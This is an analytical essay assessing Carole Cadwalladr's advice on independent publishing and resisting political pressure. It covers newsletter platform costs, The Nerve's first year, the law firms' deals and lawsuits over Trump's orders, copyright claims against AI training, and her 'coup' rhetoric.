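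Prices have changed only slightly. Ghost charges $105 a month for a list of that size, according to *Ghost Pricing*, a 2026 guide by Typeflo, another blogging company. Ghost therefore saves $1,740 a year over Substack, or nearly $2,000 with its annual discount. Beehiiv cost $96 a month on an annual plan, according to White's *Newsletter platform cost comparisons, August 2025 update* (2025). Card-processing charges are roughly the same everywhere, so they don't affect the comparison.

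Substack takes $6 of a $60 annual subscription. Ghost, at $1,260 a year for 10,000 readers, becomes cheaper once more than 210 of them pay. Below that number Substack is cheaper, and it charges nothing for a free newsletter. White's price for Ghost at 100,000 subscribers was $274 a month, which over a year equals Substack's cut from 548 subscriptions at $60. Cadwalladr has more than 123,000 subscribers. If even one in a hundred of them pays about $60 a year, Substack is probably costing her more than Ghost would.

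The fee also buys promotion, because Substack recommends newsletters to people who have just signed up for another. According to Sacra's *Substack Fee Scales With Success*, these recommendations brought the newsletter Technically 10,000 free subscribers in about four months, though many of them were not very interested. Lee concedes that a newsletter might grow more slowly elsewhere.

His example shows how many extra paying readers Substack's promotion would have to bring in to justify the fee. A writer keeps $54 of each $60 subscription on Substack, so a newsletter with 500 paying readers would need 33 more, or about 7%, to cancel out the $1,740 saving. For a newsletter with 15,000 paying readers, Lee puts the saving at $76,620, which would take about 1,420 more readers, or 9.5%, to cancel out. An unknown writer could easily get an increase of that size through recommendations. Cadwalladr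 seems to need the help much less, because she could tell her large following on Bluesky about a move.

The evidence from writers who left mostly favours leaving. Sean Highkin, who covers basketball, told The Verge that Substack sent him many readers at first and then stopped featuring him. He makes "significantly more money" on Ghost, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Writers Are Fleeing the Substack Tax*. The technology newsletter Platformer left in January 2024 and reported revenue up about 11% on the year before. Digiday interviewed several writers a year after they left, according to the blog post *After leaving Substack, writers are making more money elsewhere*. Some had stopped gaining subscribers and others had grown, but all kept a larger share of their revenue. These writers expected to manage without Substack and mostly did, but Lorenz's three backers suggest that others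 might not.

### The Nerve

Cadwalladr soon had to try building new media herself. In April 2025, Guardian News & Media sold The Observer to Tortoise Media, a six-year-old start-up, despite fierce opposition from the paper's journalists. About 60% of them took voluntary redundancy rather than transfer, according to *What happens when five seasoned journalists embrace the creator economy?*. Cadwalladr, who worked under a long-standing contract, did not have that choice, as Tortoise told her in February that it would not offer her a new contract.

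She and four colleagues from the paper's culture supplement then founded The Nerve, an online publication covering culture, politics and technology. The other four paid for the launch with their redundancy money. The journalists own the publication, which has no paywall, according to The Nerve's *A new independent media title covering culture, politics and tech*. Readers can support it for £6.95 a month, or £250 a year as founder members.

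The Nerve sent its first newsletter on 30 September 2025. Two days later it had more than 900 paying members, according to *New launch from ex-Observer staff nears 1,000 paying subscribers in a week* (Tobitt, 2025), in the trade magazine Press Gazette. The founders had hoped for 1,000 by the end of October and passed that number within another few days. By May 2026 they had 30,000 free and paying subscribers and were hiring two investigative reporters and two columnists, according to *Newsbrand launched by ex-Observer staff expands team six months on* (Tobitt, 2026).

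The number of paying subscribers reached 5,000 in September 2026, when Sarah Donaldson, the chief executive, described The Nerve as financially sustainable. Readers supply 70% of its revenue, and the other 30% comes from two donors who wish to remain anonymous, according to Tobitt (2026), in *The Nerve reaches 5,000 paying subscribers in first year*. Tobitt estimates at least £412,800 a year from readers and about £177,000 from the donors. (The Nerve also carried adverts through Beehiiv, but that split leaves almost no room for them.)

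This is an impressive first year, and readers are clearly willing to pay for journalism they could read for free. But "sustainable" is Donaldson's own word, and losing either donor could leave a sizeable gap in the budget. The donors' anonymity is also awkward for a publication that promises transparency and launched with an investigation into who funded the Tony Blair Institute. Most new newsletters will have neither wealthy donors nor a founder as well known as Cadwalladr.

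The Nerve avoided Substack for reasons close to Rossini's. At a Beehiiv conference at Google's London headquarters, Donaldson said that Substack was turning into a social network and that a publication covering technology "didn't really want to just send our audience to another social media platform" (Tobitt, 2026, *CEO sets out the case for Beehiiv versus Substack*). The founders had considered Ghost but thought it needed too much technical work, including extra software to take payments. The payments objection is doubtful, since Ghost's $29 plan includes paid subscriptions.

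Beehiiv was a good choice financially. Substack's 10% cut would come to more than £41,000 a year on Tobitt's estimate of reader income, while Beehiiv's listed price for 50,000 subscribers is about £2,000. The Nerve also belongs to Beehiiv's Media Collective, an invitation-only scheme whose benefits include legal support and checks before publication, both valuable to a journalist with Cadwalladr's history in the libel courts.

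But Beehiiv also runs on venture capital. It has raised $46.5 million, most of it in a 2024 round led by the American firm New Enterprise Associates, and it did not expect to make a profit in 2026. Its investors will eventually want their money back, as Substack's will. The blogger Adam Tinworth described an evening of drinks and talks that the company held for London's independent journalists in *Beehiiv, emerging media and the shadow of the VCs* (2026).

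The Nerve has also stayed on most of the other platforms. It asks readers to follow it on Instagram, Bluesky, X and YouTube, and lists no Mastodon account. In its first week it had 10,300 followers on X and 6,500 on Bluesky. Donaldson called WhatsApp, which Cadwalladr had likened to the Stasi, one of the "lifesavers" of the early days. Cadwalladr's own newsletter was still active on Substack in August 2026. The Nerve can take its email list elsewhere if Beehiiv's owners raise prices or sell the company, but if it left X, its followers there would have to find it again themselves.

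## Resisting political pressure

Thirteen of Cadwalladr's twenty lessons are about standing up to a government rather than about phones or publishing. In them, she advises readers to recognise what is happening, refuse to comply early, keep allies, and hold out for years without losing sight of the facts. Her advice against early compliance is the easiest to test, because in 2025 Trump threatened some of America's richest law firms and they split over whether to fight.

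### The four tasks

Lessons 1 to 4 are about recognising and naming the danger. Cadwalladr starts with Trump's picks to run intelligence, defence and health, which look to her like an attempt to destroy American democracy. She expects his government to go after journalists, publishers, writers and academics first, and doctors, teachers and accountants next. She calls this "McMuskism", meaning the anti-communist witch-hunts of the 1950s with Musk and Silicon Valley's surveillance tools added. In lesson 4 she says the fear is deliberate. This is the most useful point of the four, since a government can make threats with very little effort and may be unable or unwilling to carry them out.

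In lesson 5, Cadwalladr tells American institutions to form an emergency committee and seek advice from people who have lived under authoritarian rule. She gives the committee no agenda, but it could start by deciding which demands the institution would refuse and how long it could last without government contracts. In lesson 6, she adds that nobody needs to give in until an order arrives.

Lessons 13 and 16 are about allies. Vera Krichevskaya co-founded TV Rain, an independent Russian television station that had to leave the country in 2022. She texted Cadwalladr that people in opposition make an obvious mistake when they break off relations with those who disagree with them: "You cannot allow anger and narrow your circle." Cadwalladr's own example is David Davis, a Conservative politician she calls a "hard-right Brexiter", who supported her when a Brexit donor sued her.

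The remaining lessons are about endurance. In lesson 15 the American writer Rebecca Solnit asks people to "denormalize" what a government tries to make normal, by remembering how things worked before and why they changed. In lesson 17 Tamsin Shaw, a philosophy professor at New York University, says that people who let their rulers lie to them cannot fully recognise tyranny, so a citizen who decides that nobody can know the truth has already given up some of the ability to recognise it. Lesson 18 calls for a 30-year plan. Lessons 19 and 20 recommend ridicule, on the grounds that technology billionaires are lucky "nerds" and that a man who needs to build a rocket is probably insecure about his masculinity.

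Ridicule has a decent record as a form of political resistance. Otpor, the Serbian student movement that helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, was known for its street pranks. Trump's grievances against the television network ABC include jokes at his expense, according to Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026). The federal broadcasting regulator began an unusually early review of the licences of ABC's stations. ABC could afford lawyers, and a judge blocked the review in November 2026 as a likely breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

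### "Wait for the memo" and the law firms

In early 2025 Trump signed a series of orders against law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. He threatened to take away their lawyers' security clearances, bar the lawyers from federal buildings and cancel their clients' government contracts. Four of the firms sued, while nine others made deals, promising free legal work for causes Trump supported.

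| Firms | Order against them? | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey | Yes | Sued | Judges struck down all four orders |
| Paul Weiss | Yes | Made a deal | $40 million of free work |
| Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader | No | Made deals | $100 million each |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher | No | Made deals | $125 million each |

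The pledges total $940 million. Read strictly, lesson 6 rules out eight of the nine deals but not the first, because an order had already named Paul Weiss when it settled. The other eight firms gave in before any order named them, and each promised at least two and a half times as much as Paul Weiss. Axios (2025) noted in April of that year, when Trump announced five deals in a day, that he was getting bigger concessions with less leverage. Following Cadwalladr's rule would have saved those firms a lot of money if Trump had been bluffing, but would otherwise have left them in the same position as the four that sued.

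Those four firms won their cases. In May 2025, three judges appointed by presidents of both parties struck down the orders against Perkins Coie, WilmerHale and Jenner & Block, according to The Hill's *Law firms targeted by Trump are on a winning streak against him*. In June, Loren AliKhan, the judge who later blocked the ABC review, ruled that the order against Susman Godfrey was illegal retaliation and violated the First Amendment, according to The Texas Lawbook.

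The government appealed. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the court that it would drop the case, then changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. Three appeal judges in Washington, two appointed by Barack Obama and one by Trump, heard the arguments on 14 May. The government's lawyer mainly argued that courts cannot review a president's decisions about security clearances, which may be the government's best chance of saving part of the orders. Lawyers expected a ruling within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026), but the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

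Paul Weiss had argued that $40 million was little compared with the clients and talented lawyers it might lose by fighting. More than 260 lawyers still left in the year after the deal, 70% more than in the year before, according to *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026). One of them, a former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, joined Jenner & Block and praised its willingness to fight. Lawyers change firms for many reasons, and most of the 260 did not give theirs, but an emergency committee of the kind Cadwalladr recommends should weigh the risks of surrender as carefully as those of a lawsuit.

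There is a case for the deals. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* reported "little outward sign" of any effect on the firms' business five months after the first deal, and said some of the firms were taking cases against the administration. The legal commentator David Lat said in mid-2026 that things had not turned out so badly for the firms that settled.

In July 2026, the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms for their communications with Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. Some firms feared that resisting would bring the orders they had made deals to avoid, according to Masnick (2026), in *law firms*, a page of the technology blog Techdirt. The subpoenas fit Cadwalladr's warning in lesson 6 that "Power will come to you, anyway." But the four firms that fought were subpoenaed too, so defiance did not protect them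 either. The demands grew out of a lawsuit by the American Bar Association rather than a new campaign against the firms, and Strom found in March that Trump had not targeted another firm since the rulings.

The rule worked well for these firms, but they were unusually well placed to follow it. They had hundreds of lawyers and could pay for more. The orders stated why Trump had picked each firm, which made retaliation easy to prove. The firms also chose whether to sue, so those with the best chances of winning may have been the most likely to try.

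None of this applies to a migrant in a detention centre or a teacher whose head teacher has received a complaint about them. They can lose a job, or the right to stay in the country, long before a judge rules. The big firms' surrender made things worse for such people, because many stopped taking immigration cases for free. A lawyer who visited detainees in El Paso told Strom that they often didn't know why they were there. Small firms with less fear of retribution have taken on a large share of the cases against the administration, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*, but each can take only a limited number. Cadwalladr concedes in lesson 6 that not everyone can stand and fight. She could because 30,000 people gave almost £1 million towards her defence.

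Winning in court may not be enough, either. By August 2026 Reuters had counted 75 rulings against the administration in 93 First Amendment cases. But Political Wire's *Trump Finds Ways Around Adverse Court Rulings* (2026) quotes a November article in which the Washington Post reported that the administration had repeatedly found ways to do what it wanted after losing.

### Refusing consent to AI training

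In her TED talk, Cadwalladr applied the idea of refusal to AI companies. She objected that OpenAI had used her intellectual property, labour and personal data to train ChatGPT, which could now imitate her. "And I did not consent," she said. In the accompanying newsletter she called this "data rape". She also said in April 2025 that AI was "as dumb as a rock", an opinion that later systems have made outdated.

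She then attacked The Guardian for signing a licensing deal with OpenAI soon after it decided to sell The Observer, saying "it married its rapist." The deal, announced in February 2025, lets ChatGPT show short summaries and extracts of Guardian journalism with credit to the paper. Her metaphor is ugly and obscures the question of who gets to consent. A British newspaper normally owns the copyright in what its staff write, while a freelance like Cadwalladr keeps it unless her contract transfers it. A publisher can therefore agree to a deal that many of its writers would refuse.

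Cadwalladr advised using copyright law while it lasts, because the British government was "trying to tear [it] up" to please Silicon Valley and Trump. Copyright would help with only part of her complaint. It protects her articles but not her style, so an imitation that copies none of her sentences is probably lawful. Her labour has no separate protection, and her personal data comes under a different law.

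British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial. In December 2024 the government proposed extending this exception to commercial AI training unless the owner opted out, so the threat to copyright was real. Parliament passed a data act in June 2025 that left the rule unchanged but required ministers to report on the subject. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, so the existing law remained in place, as Cadwalladr had wanted.

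Copyright is hard to enforce against AI companies. In the first big British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability AI had trained its image generator in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy. A British writer may therefore have to sue in the United States, where Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That settlement covered pirated copies of books but not newspaper articles. For most freelancers, the realistic way to follow Cadwalladr's advice is to read contracts before signing them and to join a collective claim if there is one.

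### Had it all come true?

Cadwalladr declared in February 2025, about five weeks after Trump took office, that nearly all her predictions had come true. Much of the list was too vague to be proved wrong. "It's already later than you think" and "The chilling will be real and immediate" give no date or measure, so almost any bad news would seem to confirm them. The more specific statements were less accurate.

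Cadwalladr's best forecast was that institutions would quickly "cower". By February there was little evidence of this, though ABC had already paid $15 million to settle Trump's libel suit. Stronger evidence came in March and April, when nine law firms made deals with him in just over three weeks.

Cadwalladr was also right that Musk would help to dismantle the federal government. His cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had access to the Treasury's computer systems within weeks of the inauguration. But Trump had announced DOGE five days before her column appeared, so the prediction required little foresight.

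The order of victims in lesson 2 was wrong. In June 2025 Cadwalladr herself told the American news programme Democracy Now! that the process had begun with immigrants and foreign students, "the people with the fewest rights", which fits lesson 10 much better. The cases Reuters counted do bear out the general warning that others would follow the press, since they involved journalists, lawyers, students, protesters and a US senator. Reason's summary of those cases does not mention doctors or accountants.

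Lesson 18 has aged worst. Cadwalladr wrote that "Elon Musk isn't worrying about the midterms" because he was thinking about Mars. US News reported in October 2026 that Musk had spent $366 million by then, so he was plainly paying attention to the midterms as well as to Mars. Her broader point, that billionaires can plan further ahead than politicians, may still be true.

Cadwalladr has been more cautious elsewhere. When asked in April 2025 whether she felt vindicated, she said she did not, and would only if Britain properly investigated foreign interference in its politics (Snoddy, 2025, *Why are people not bothered?*).

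### "Coup", "collaborators" and dickheads

Cadwalladr told the TED audience, "It's a coup," and said that people cannot fight what they will not name. Her supporters took up the word. The British newspaper Byline Times described a "full-scale 'digital coup'" when it introduced an extract by Cadwalladr titled *This Is What a Digital Coup Looks Like*. The Nerd Reich ranked the talk among the most important of our time.

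A coup is normally an illegal seizure of power by a small group. Cadwalladr's main evidence for a coup was that DOGE staff had gone into one department after another and taken data that she said they had no right to see. On Democracy Now! she said they had taken 314 databases, apparently misremembering a New York Times article that had counted 314 kinds of personal information. But even by her account, Musk was acting for an elected president. Kottke's objection that describing events as Musk's coup places too little blame on Trump and Congress also applies here.

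The November 2026 elections are a stronger reason to doubt the word "coup". Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by WilmerHale, one of the four law firms that sued Trump. Cadwalladr had said, "Coups are like concrete. When they stop moving, they set." If this was a coup, it had not set after nearly two years. She could fairly reply that a failed coup is still a coup, and that people who heeded warnings like hers helped it to fail. The danger also remains, because the Supreme Court significantly expanded presidential power in its latest term, according to Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court*.

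"Backsliding" fits the evidence better than "coup". Political scientists use the term for elected leaders who weaken the checks on their own power. Eighteen scholars drew the comparison with backsliding in a brief supporting the law firms, which States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* summarises. The choice of word affects what people do, because someone who believes a coup has succeeded has much less reason to vote than someone who sees backsliding.

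Cadwalladr called the technology companies' leaders "collaborators", which implies that they had a choice. But in the same talk she showed a picture of them at Trump's inauguration, described it as "tech bros in hostage situations" and told the audience that their chief executives had been "taken captive". She seems to have meant that they gave up their independence willingly, like the Russian businessmen whom Vladimir Putin allowed to get rich in return for loyalty. Her example was Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an oil magnate who spent ten years in prison after falling out with Putin.

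The Russian comparison is more useful as a warning that an autocrat can withdraw favours than as a forecast, since Musk quarrelled publicly with Trump in June 2025 and kept both his companies and his freedom. Cadwalladr defended the comparison that month, arguing that Americans were in one respect more vulnerable than Russians because American technology companies are part of everyone's daily life, whereas Russia's oligarchs were merely business leaders. She was more hesitant about her language then than she had been at TED. After calling the US government "an authoritarian regime", she said she hesitated to use the word, but that this was what the country was becoming.

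By May 2026 Cadwalladr was warning DW of "a techno-fascist future", though she insisted that nothing was inevitable. That insistence matters more than the label, and it fits lesson 5, where she says the other side wants people to feel powerless.

Cadwalladr's insults are harder to reconcile with her advice on allies. In the heading of lesson 13, "Even dickheads love their dogs", she insults the people she asks readers to befriend. An OpenAI engineer who has just heard her employer accused of rape is unlikely to stay and talk, even if Cadwalladr means to mock only billionaires and seek allies among everyone else. She did try to separate the two groups at TED, where she told the technology workers in the room that they, unlike their bosses, had a choice. But Krichevskaya's advice was to keep the circle wide, and David Davis would probably have helped Cadwalladr less if she had begun by calling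 him a collaborator.
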